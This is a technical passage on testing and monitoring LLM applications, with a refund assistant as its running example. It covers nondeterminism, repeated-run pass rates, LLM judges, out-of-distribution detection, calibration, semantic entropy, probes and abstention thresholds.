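A language system can still give different replies to the same input when its temperature is set to zero, which makes it pick the most probable token at every step. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was sent 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to an open model with 235 billion weights. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

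The variation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model with a fixed number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

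A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their additions differently for different batch sizes, so other customers' traffic changes the rounding in a request. The changes are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same probability, they can determine which one the model outputs. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the reply can diverge.

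Thinking Machines Lab notes that the kernels normally used to generate text give identical results when the whole batch is identical. It therefore argues against many engineers' explanation that replies vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Its engineers wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then matched. The new kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used serving program. An operator who rents a model depends on the provider to offer such an option.

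Identical outputs at temperature zero make a fault easier to reproduce, but they are weak evidence of how the model handles similar inputs. A customer who adds a comma may get a different answer. Testing at temperature zero can also give misleading results if the live assistant runs at a higher temperature, because no customer uses that setting.

### Pass rates instead of single passes

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat each reply as one draw from a distribution of possible replies. They estimate that distribution by sending the same request many times, each time in a new session, and counting the outcomes. An engineer can repeat a test in the same way, but passing every run is weaker evidence of reliability than most people expect.

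Suppose the assistant fails a test with probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent. The probability of 20 passes in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. To find the highest failure rate that 20 passes leave plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

An assistant that gives one customer in seven the wrong refund period could still pass a test 20 times out of 20. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 straight passes, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

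Large suites, by contrast, can fail often even when nothing has changed. If a suite has 200 independent tests and each passes 99% of the time, the probability that all of them pass is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, so the suite would fail on about 87% of runs. A team that reruns it until everything passes will also let real faults through.

Engineers can avoid both problems by running each test repeatedly and setting a pass rate. Suppose a test counts as passed if at least 18 of 20 runs succeed. If each run has a 99% chance of success, the test will fail only about once in a thousand attempts, and all 200 tests will pass together about 82% of the time. If a change lowers the success rate of one test's runs to 70%, that test will fail 96% of the time. A drop to 80% would go undetected about one time in five. The suite needs 4,000 model calls instead of 200, so teams tend to repeat only the important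 tests.

The threshold should depend on how much harm a failure would do. A shop may tolerate a clumsy greeting in two replies out of 20, but not a single refund to the wrong account. Setting one threshold for the whole suite requires fewer runs. For example, 200 tests could be run once each, with at most five failures allowed, a limit that an unchanged system would meet about 98% of the time. But a system could then pass while failing a critical test every time, as long as it did well on the others.

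These calculations depend on independent runs, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that nobody can verify independence for a closed model behind a company's interface. Twenty requests sent within a few seconds may share the same server conditions. A sample may also miss rare failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that general test frameworks such as PyTest have no built-in way to make assertions about outputs that vary, and it calls for assertions about the distribution over repeated runs. Until tools that support this are common, teams have to code the repeated runs and the threshold themselves.

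### Where ordinary unit tests still work

Unit tests are still useful for a language system, because much of the system is ordinary software. Sculley and colleagues wrote that a mature machine-learning system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of that code. That was a rough estimate for an earlier generation of systems, but developers can still specify the behaviour of the search step, the order lookup and the serving code around a language model.

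*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends unit tests for every component that behaves deterministically, such as tools, memory and knowledge bases. One of its sample tests checks whether a user can read another user's stored data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code for testing a web search tool. The test replaces the search service with a mock that returns a fixed reply, then checks that the tool passes on the results, rejects an empty query and returns a clear message when the service is down. These tests take milliseconds and never call the model.

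Programmers can also test the code that reads the model's output by feeding it outputs they write themselves, but many teams neglect to do this. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular open-source agents in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*. Agents are programs in which a model carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. The researchers traced which parts of the surrounding code, called the harness, depended on the model's output. These parts made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, the points where a program chooses between paths.

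On average, the developers' own tests ran only 44% of those lines and 41% of those branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, a research tool, to 93% in Kimi Code, a programming assistant. A test can run a line without noticing a fault in it, so the researchers also planted small artificial faults. The tests detected 34% of them on average.

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this code. It works out what data and state each component needs from the others, because a test that doesn't supply them never reaches the code in question. HarnessTester found 122 bugs in the agents, of which 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. On a set of 250 bugs from the projects' history, its tests detected 43, while the best rival tool detected two. Tests of the harness can therefore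 find many bugs that teams have overlooked, but HarnessTester still missed most of the historical ones.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests rarely covered extreme inputs, deliberate attacks or failures across several tool calls. Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Untestable?*, analysed 99 reports by students who had built applications on language models for a university course. The students combined traditional checks of the source code with evaluations of how their applications behaved. Public repositories and coursework are poor evidence of what large companies do in private, where the gaps in testing may be smaller.

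### Exact checks on the output

The cheapest tests of the model itself use ordinary code to check narrow requirements that do have an oracle. For the refund assistant, a program can check that:

- the reply is in the required format and within a sensible length
- every document it cites exists and contains the passage it quotes
- an order lookup uses the number of an order that belongs to this customer
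- a proposed refund is no larger than the price paid

An engineer can create more such checks by changing the output format. If the model has to put the refund period in a separate numeric field, a program can compare that number with the policy and ignore the surrounding wording. But the field may disagree with the sentence shown to the customer, so the engineer still needs a way to compare the two.

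*Eval-driven development*, a guide by Girme, Miller and other engineers at Airbnb, recommends checking format and length in every system before running any more expensive evaluation. It also advises against relying on the prompt alone to produce the required format. Many providers let a developer supply a schema that the output must follow, which formally describes the permitted fields and types.

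Their guide illustrates the limits of such checks with a simplified and partly fictional case. A team reads 100 replies from a new support assistant and finds invented policy details in 15, too much text in eight, refusals of valid questions in five and broken formatting in three. Code can catch the broken formatting and probably most of the long replies, but not an invented policy detail in a short, well-formed answer.

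### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test examines only a model's outputs on groups of related inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method, CheckList, which was developed for the models of that time. The paper applies it to several tasks, including sentiment analysis, which means classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. For each type of test, the table gives one example, the failure rate of Google's commercial model on it, and a version for the refund assistant.

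| Type | Principle | Example from 2020 | Failures | Refund version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A simple input has a known answer | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% | "How long do refunds take?" must yield five working days |
| Invariance | An irrelevant change leaves the answer alone | A different place name in a message to an airline | 20.8% | A different customer name must not change the refund period |
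| Directional expectation | A relevant change moves the answer in a known direction | Adding "You are lame" must not make the message more positive | 34.6% | An earlier purchase date must not turn a refused return into an accepted one |

The CheckList method is less dated than the failure rates, which come from 2019 and 2020 models. A team used CheckList on its commercial sentiment model, which it had already tested extensively, and found new bugs. In another study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs.

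Templates account for part of that productivity. An engineer who writes ten phrasings of a question and combines them with 20 products and five countries gets 1,000 tests. These tests are less varied than 1,000 real requests, and a single fault can make hundreds of them fail, so the number of failures is a poor measure of the number of faults.

Invariance and directional tests also avoid much of the oracle problem. They compare two outputs, so an engineer can run them on logged requests that nobody has labelled. But an assistant that tells everybody "ten days" passes every invariance test on the refund period, even if the answer is wrong. Engineers therefore also need some minimum-functionality tests.

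The sentiment models returned a label, but an assistant returns text that varies even when nothing relevant has changed. Garcia-Lorite and Merino deal with this by sorting replies into outcomes with the same meaning, which they did by hand, and comparing how often each outcome occurs. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}|p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of outcome $i$ before and after the change. Suppose that under one customer name the assistant says five days in 90% of replies, says ten days in 5% and declines to answer in 5%. Under another name the shares are 75%, 20% and 5%. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or $(0.15 + 0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.15$.

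A distance above zero can be due to chance rather than a failure. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, the accuracy of two batches of 20 replies will differ by about seven percentage points on average. Garcia-Lorite and Merino estimate this uncertainty by resampling their data. They also warn that sorting replies into outcomes can introduce errors and needs its own validation.

### Reference answers

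When a question has a fairly definite answer, an expert can write a reference answer in advance. A program can check short facts by looking for an exact match. For longer replies, it can measure how similar the embeddings of the reply and the reference are. These similarity scores are a weak check of factual accuracy, because "refunds take ten days" and "refunds take five days" share every word but one. It is safer to give both texts to a person or an LLM judge and ask whether the reply states the same facts.

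Writing references takes up experts' time, so some teams have a language model write them. Saberidokht reports that about three quarters of such references at Airbnb changed when the model wrote them again from the same inputs. A new version of a product could score higher or lower only because the references changed.

Airbnb's solution was to store each reference and reuse it until someone changes how references are generated. The company also stores every judge's score and reuses it when the same output comes up again under the same judge settings and measure. This also saves money, because many outputs are identical across versions, and it lets an evaluation that crashes after 8,000 examples resume where it stopped.

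Storing references makes results repeatable but not more accurate. If the first stored reference is wrong, the test will penalise correct answers from every later version of the assistant. Saberidokht objects to majority votes among repeated judgements because they converge on the judge's usual opinion rather than the truth. The same objection applies to a stored score, which is a single opinion. References also need a link to the policy they rely on, so that they are marked as out of date when the refund period changes.

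### Rubrics and LLM judges

Tone, clarity and faithfulness to a source are hard to check with code or against a single reference answer. Human experts can assess them, but this is slow and expensive. An LLM judge can apply a rubric, a written list of criteria, to thousands of outputs. Girme and colleagues give a rubric for short explanations of why a home suits a traveller. The judge scores the text 1 if it reads cleanly and 0 if it contains any listed fault, such as a sales tone, jargon or an internal company term. The rubric includes three graded examples, and the judge must give reasons with its score.

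Girme and colleagues recommend a separate judge for each quality, and prefer three to five good judges to 20 or 30 noisy ones. They argue that if two people can't apply a rubric consistently, a model can't either. When experts disagree about an example, the team should settle the disagreement before automating anything.

To validate a judge, a team has people label 50 to 100 outputs, including bad ones, and compares their labels with the judge's scores. Girme and colleagues aim for agreement in the high 80s or 90s, in per cent. Agreement alone can flatter a judge when most outputs are good. Suppose people label 90 replies as good and ten as bad:

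| | People: good | People: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 85 | 6 |
| Judge: bad | 5 | 4 |

The judge agrees with people on 89 replies out of 100, but it missed six of the ten bad ones. A judge that approved everything would have reached 90%. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that Girme and colleagues suggest, corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.89. The expected agreement $p_e$ is what two independent graders with these totals would reach, which is $0.90 \times 0.91 + 0.10 \times 0.09$, or 0.828. Kappa is then 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Reporting separately how many bad outputs the judge caught also helps, since those are the ones a team wants to find. The overall rejection rates here are similar, 9% for the judge and 10% for people, even though the judge often rejects the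 wrong replies.

In the support-assistant case from Airbnb's guide, a judge of faithfulness at first agreed with the product manager 78% of the time because it was rejecting accurate paraphrases. After the team clarified the rubric and added examples, agreement rose to 88%. The team had 60 labelled examples, so 88% means about 53 matches, and the true agreement could plausibly be between 78% and 94%. The estimate is also likely to be too high if the team measured it on the examples it used to improve the rubric. A second labelled set that nobody looks at while revising the rubric gives a fairer test.

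Judges also have systematic biases. When they compare two answers, they may favour the first or the second because of its position. They tend to prefer longer answers, and some prefer text produced by the model they run on. A judge can agree well with people on the labelled set and still mislead when a change to the product triggers one of these biases. For instance, if a new prompt doubles the length of the assistant's replies, a judge biased towards longer answers will report an improvement.

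Engineers can look for such biases by running invariance tests on the judge. They show it each pair of answers in both orders and count a preference only if it picks the same answer twice. To test for length bias, they pad an answer with repetition and check that its score doesn't rise. Girme and colleagues recommend that the judge be a different model from the one it grades, which reduces the risk of self-preference. Related models may still share biases, so comparing the judge's scores with human labels on each model's outputs is a better test.

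Even a well-validated judge is noisy. At Airbnb, the same judge's scores moved by about one per cent between runs on the same data, while the real differences between versions were often only one to three per cent. Saberidokht gives the example of two systems that score 0.812 and 0.819. A gap that small may come from the judge, so she would want to see it persist with other judges and samples before acting on it. Statistics cannot correct for a judge that measures the wrong thing. Teams also need to revalidate a judge when they change its model or prompt, or when new kinds of failure appear.

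### End-to-end runs

The most resource-intensive tests send realistic requests through the whole production path. Engineers at Airbnb had validated language detection, preprocessing, the model and the serving software separately, but the combined system still behaved in ways they didn't expect. They now run a small set of inputs through the whole system for each release candidate, a version that is ready for release unless it fails a test. They measure output quality and tail latency, the delay for the slowest requests.

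The value of such a set depends on its inputs. Airbnb's engineers divide their traffic into groups and take the most cases from the largest ones, but they include more rare cases than their share of traffic would justify. These are especially unusual locales (combinations of language and region) and types of input that the component tests cover poorly. The engineers also add cases from past incidents so that an old fault can't return unnoticed.

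Engineers oversample rare kinds of input because a proportional sample contains too few of them to measure their error rate reliably. In the earlier example, 5% of a shop's requests were in Arabic, and the error rate was 20% in Arabic and 2% in English. A proportional sample of 200 requests would contain about ten in Arabic, with about two errors among them. A sample of 100 requests in each language would contain about 20 Arabic errors, enough to show the problem clearly. The raw error rate in this second sample is 11%, much higher than the rate customers experience. To estimate the live rate, the engineers weight each language's error rate by its share of traffic, which gives 2.9%.

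Saberidokht lists some of the faults that surface in such runs: the language detector misclassified messages that mixed two languages, preprocessing cut off a field that the model relied on, and delays rose suddenly because of how components interacted with stored results. Saberidokht doesn't report the size of the set or the number of faults it has caught, so the list is good evidence that such faults exist but not of how many a set like this would miss. A set built from known traffic and old incidents is least likely to include a new kind of failure, and systems do fail in production after passing every test.

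An assistant can also give a correct final answer despite making a mistake in an earlier step. The refund assistant might look up the wrong customer's order and still say "five days", because the period is the same for everyone. Girme and colleagues therefore evaluate agents at three levels: the individual step, such as one tool call; the trajectory, or whole sequence of steps; and the session, which they assess by whether the user achieved their goal. They record every step with its inputs and outputs, so exact checks can confirm that the assistant called the order lookup with the right number. A judge or a person assesses whether the conversation solved the customer's problem.

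## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and unreliable answers one request at a time

Tests before release only cover inputs that somebody thought to include. After release, an assistant's operator can also check each request as it arrives and hold back a doubtful answer before the customer sees it. The check can look for inputs unlike the training data or for answers likely to be wrong. These are different problems, though engineers often confuse them because unfamiliar inputs get worse answers on average. For example, a shop's assistant can give the right refund period when asked a strange question about a kettle, but give last year's refund period when asked the shop's most common question.

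Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, measured both how accurately classifiers handle unfamiliar text and how well a detector recognises it. A classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative was right on 93.8% of film reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews of other businesses. Another classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, and its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentences came from a different source. The detector distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs very well in both experiments. An operator who withheld every flagged answer would have avoided many errors on the sentence pairs but gained nothing on the Yelp reviews.

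Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct flags against false ones. For a detector of unfamiliar inputs, this is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. For a detector of errors, it is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The detector in the 2021 experiments achieved 0.987 on the Yelp reviews and 0.946 on the sentence pairs.

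### Perplexity

That detector used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It equals $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token that training minimises. In the earlier example, "Refunds take five days" had a loss of 1.07, so its perplexity is about 2.9. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on the familiar texts and flagged new inputs with high perplexity. They compared perplexity with a simpler signal, the probability that the task's own classifier gave to its chosen label.

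| What changed | Example | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, such as style or subject | Film reviews, then Yelp reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Meaning that matters to the task | News from five categories, then from 36 others | 0.602 | 0.789 |

Perplexity depends on every word, so it rises sharply when the vocabulary or style changes. A new category of news in the same newspaper's style barely affects it. The classifier's confidence depends mostly on the words that help it choose a label, so it responds to new categories but not to new vocabulary or style. In a shop's refund assistant, perplexity would probably flag a message in heavy slang. It could miss a polite, ordinary question about customs duty, even if the shop had never handled one.

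Perplexity also fails as a detector when unfamiliar inputs are repetitive. When the researchers tested it on sentence pairs with "and true is true" added five times, the AUROC dropped to 0.196. Language models predict repeated text easily, so the detector usually rated these odd inputs as more familiar than the normal ones.

### Distance in embedding space

Instead of asking how predictable a text is, an engineer can ask how far its embedding lies from the embeddings of known texts. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged the activations in a model's final layer over all the tokens of a text, which gives one vector $z$ per text. They summarised the training vectors by their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. They then computed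 the Mahalanobis distance, here without the square root that some definitions include:

$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated and average zero, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input at (2, 0) has a distance of $2^2/4 = 1$, while an input at (0, 2) has a distance of $2^2/0.25 = 16$. Both inputs are 2 units from the mean in a straight line, but the training data often vary by 2 in the first number and almost never in the second.

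Some texts are far from any collection they are compared with, for instance because they are very long or badly formatted. Ren and colleagues therefore took each text's distance to the training data and subtracted its distance to a broad collection of web pages. The result, the relative Mahalanobis distance, is negative when a text is closer to the training data than to the web pages.

They tested these scores on a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles. When it summarised articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the perplexity of its summaries had an AUROC of only 0.424, because these summaries were slightly more predictable to the model than those of BBC articles. The distance of the summaries had an AUROC of 0.944, and the relative distance 0.958. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A model can easily give a high probability to a stock sentence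 like that, but the sentence's embedding is very different from that of a proper summary.

Distance scores can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In a translation experiment, none of the scores could distinguish legal texts as coming from a new source. Those texts shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did. Missing them did little harm because the model translated them well.

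A more basic weakness is that the formula assumes training inputs form a single cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the embeddings of text-generation models form several clusters. Suppose a shop's requests fall into two equal clusters, one about clothes and one about kitchenware, centred on −5 and +5 along one direction, each with a variance of 1. Taken together, the requests would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. An ordinary kitchenware request at 5 would then have a distance of $25/26$, or 0.96, while a bizarre request at 0 would have a distance of zero. Classifiers avoid this by fitting a separate mean for each class. An operator could similarly sort requests into groups and measure the distance to the nearest group.

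### When the pretraining data is unknown

Ren and colleagues knew which articles they had used for fine-tuning, but an operator who rents a general assistant doesn't know what is in its pretraining data. That data may well include something on every topic a customer could raise, in which case it has no useful centre from which to measure distance. Perplexity is also hard to interpret because Seegmiller and Preum found that it hardly changed between groups of users whose requests were clearly different.

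Even if the assistant's activations are hidden, the operator can still compare each request with a collection of its own, such as 10,000 past requests whose answers people have checked. The operator can run a small embedding model to turn each request into a vector. It then sets aside some of the checked requests, measures their distances from the rest, and flags any new request that is further from the rest than 99% of those set aside. This will also flag about 1% of ordinary requests.

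A flag now means that the shop has not checked anything similar, whatever the model saw in training. A question in Portuguese may be new to the shop but routine for the model. By contrast, a request for the fifth working day when the weekend is Friday and Saturday looks much like ordinary questions about working days but is harder. Checks on inputs also miss changes to the refund policy, so an operator has to look at the answer to tell whether it is wrong.

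### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The signal of a wrong answer that takes the least computation is the average probability the model gave to its own output tokens, expressed here as perplexity. It works best on familiar inputs. In the summarisation experiment, the rank correlation between perplexity and human ratings of quality was 0.256 on BBC articles, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and only 0.068 on chat dialogues. Across all the datasets, perplexity alone reached 0.300, the relative distance of the output 0.385, and a combination of scores 0.422. Measuring unfamiliarity therefore also helps in judging answers, because it indicates when to give less weight to a model's confidence.

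Written reasoning affects token probabilities, as does the choice of wording. Once the model has written three paragraphs that lead to "ten days", it is almost certain to write "ten" in the conclusion, however poor the reasoning was. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that chain-of-thought distorts token probabilities as a measure of uncertainty and leads to overconfidence. It studied models that take images as well as text, so the size of the effect may differ in a text-only assistant.

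A program can also prompt the model to assess its own answer. In a method called P(True), the program shows the model a proposed answer, prompts it to judge whether the answer is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True". In another method, called stated confidence, the model writes a number from 0 to 100 beside its answer. This works even when the provider hides token probabilities.

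Confidence is calibrated if answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. To measure this, engineers sort labelled answers into bands of confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert a_m - c_m\rvert$$

Band $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ answers, $a_m$ is the share of the band's answers that are right, and $c_m$ is their average confidence. Suppose an assistant states 95% confidence in 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 75% confidence in another 40, of which 28 (70%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

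Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence will help to find errors. An assistant that states 90% every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. Confidence that is too high but reliably rises with accuracy is easier to correct, because an operator can use labelled answers to convert a stated 95% into 80%. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses both calibration and AUROC, and adds the share of errors made with at least 90% confidence. In the example, that share is half, because 12 of the 24 errors had a stated confidence of 95%.

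### Agreement among answers and semantic entropy

If a model invents a refund period, it may invent a different one the next time. Semantic entropy uses this variation to detect errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to the same question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model decides. The entropy of the groups is then

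$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. The simplest version takes $p_c$ to be the share of answers in the group, so it needs only the text of the answers. It performed about as well as a version that uses token probabilities.

Suppose six of the ten answers give five days, three give ten days and one gives two weeks. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

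in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers give five days, there is one group with a share of 1 and the entropy is 0, however differently they are worded. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would count as ten outcomes and give the maximum, $\ln 10$ or 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics, with six open models from 2023. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. P(True) averaged 0.698, entropy without grouping 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's activations 0.687. The models answered without source text, which made them give more invented answers than they would have if given the right passage.

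The grouping step can wrongly separate correct answers. When asked when a television service was launched, a model sometimes gave the year 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and reported uncertainty. Long answers need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. The researchers split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to each question.

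The method does not detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. If last year's policy is still in the system prompt, all ten answers will probably give ten days and the entropy will be 0, just as it would be if they were all correct. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, Farquhar warned that it "won't catch" consistent mistakes.

### Results on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write a long chain-of-thought before answering, might need different signals. They may generate and reject several answers in a single run, so a second run may add less information. A second run also takes more compute, because the model has to generate a whole new chain.

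Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) on 17 sets of questions. They measured stated confidence, agreement (the share of samples that give the most common answer) and the average of the two. If two samples give the same answer, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, agreement is 1, average confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925.

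| AUROC for telling right answers from wrong | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects | Law alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.574 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 | 0.594 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.668 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 | 0.654 |
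| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 | 0.681 |

On average, the combination with two samples did better than either signal alone with eight. In law, however, agreement among eight samples did slightly better than the combination with two. The advantage in mathematics may come from training, since developers use reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly in that field. A shop's refund policy is probably more like law than mathematics, so an operator shouldn't count on the higher scores seen in mathematics.

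Most of these questions were multiple choice, which makes agreement easy to count. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, as in semantic entropy, and this step introduces its own errors. All three models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, so the ranking of the methods is more likely to carry over than the exact scores.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To train one to detect errors, engineers collect answers that people have marked right or wrong, record the model's activations for each answer, and fit the classifier to predict the marks from the activations. Running the probe adds very little computation to each request because the model computes the activations anyway. Only an operator with access to the model's internals can use one.

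Published scores for probes are often inflated. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using up to 12 open models. Four of the datasets put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a program that compared only the wording of the two answers, with no access to a model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. A probe with a similar score on HaluEval may have learned only these differences in wording.

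The other two datasets don't have this flaw. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, two probes trained on labelled answers reached about 0.91, while methods that don't use labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, where the answers are supposed to follow retrieved documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. This is discouraging for a support assistant, which also answers from retrieved documents.

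These results are less conclusive than they look. Each dataset had only about 100 test answers, so the tests could have missed a modest signal on RAGTruth. An automated judge supplied the HaluBench labels, and a probe could learn patterns in that judge's labelling. Each dataset's labels were also the same for all 12 models tested, which suggests that the models were reading stored answers from other systems. A model's activations may contain less information about another system's mistakes than about its own. That could also help explain why semantic entropy did well in the 2024 study and poorly here.

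### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors find wrong answers that a model repeats. For each question, they generated one answer at temperature zero and 15 more at a higher temperature. They counted an error as repeated if the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same. They scored each detector separately on repeated and varying errors, using four open models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science. The table gives the range of AUROC values.

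| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails here because of how it is defined. Repeated errors have almost no entropy, while some right answers vary a little, so the wrong answers look more reliable than the right ones. The other methods' lower scores are more informative, since a probe is not bound by its definition to miss repeated errors.

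In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew from a few billion weights to more than 70 billion, but errors repeated across samples stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer and trained another probe on its activations. This only helps with errors that come from the first model's weights. If both models read a prompt with last year's refund policy, they will probably agree on ten days. An exact check against the current policy would catch that error more reliably and with less computation.

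### Why most flags can be wrong

How useful a flag is depends on how rare the thing it looks for is. Suppose 5% of a shop's requests are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Familiar | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 of every 1,000 requests, and only 40 of those flags, about 30%, are correct. The detector is still reasonably good, with an AUROC of about 0.93 if its scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Most of its flags are wrong because familiar requests are so common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the unfamiliar ones.

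A flag for unfamiliarity is an even weaker sign that an answer is wrong. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of unfamiliar requests and 4% of familiar ones wrong, and that within each group, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be flagged. The 135 flagged requests would then include about 12 of the 48 wrong answers. An operator who withheld every flagged answer would block those 12 along with 123 correct answers, and the other 36 wrong answers would still reach customers.

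An error detector's flags are more often correct when errors are common. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of hard questions over several turns, average hallucination rates were 53.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and 60.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If 54% of answers are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones will be correct in about 90% of its flags. An operator therefore needs to estimate its own system's error rate before it can judge a detector, and a benchmark built to be hard doesn't provide that estimate.

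### Setting a threshold for abstention

Abstention means declining to answer or passing the request to a person or another system. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. The best threshold follows from two costs. Let $q$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of a wrong answer and $C_a$ the cost of abstaining, with both costs measured relative to a right answer. Answering has an expected cost of $qC_e$, so it is better to abstain when

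$$q > \frac{C_a}{C_e}$$

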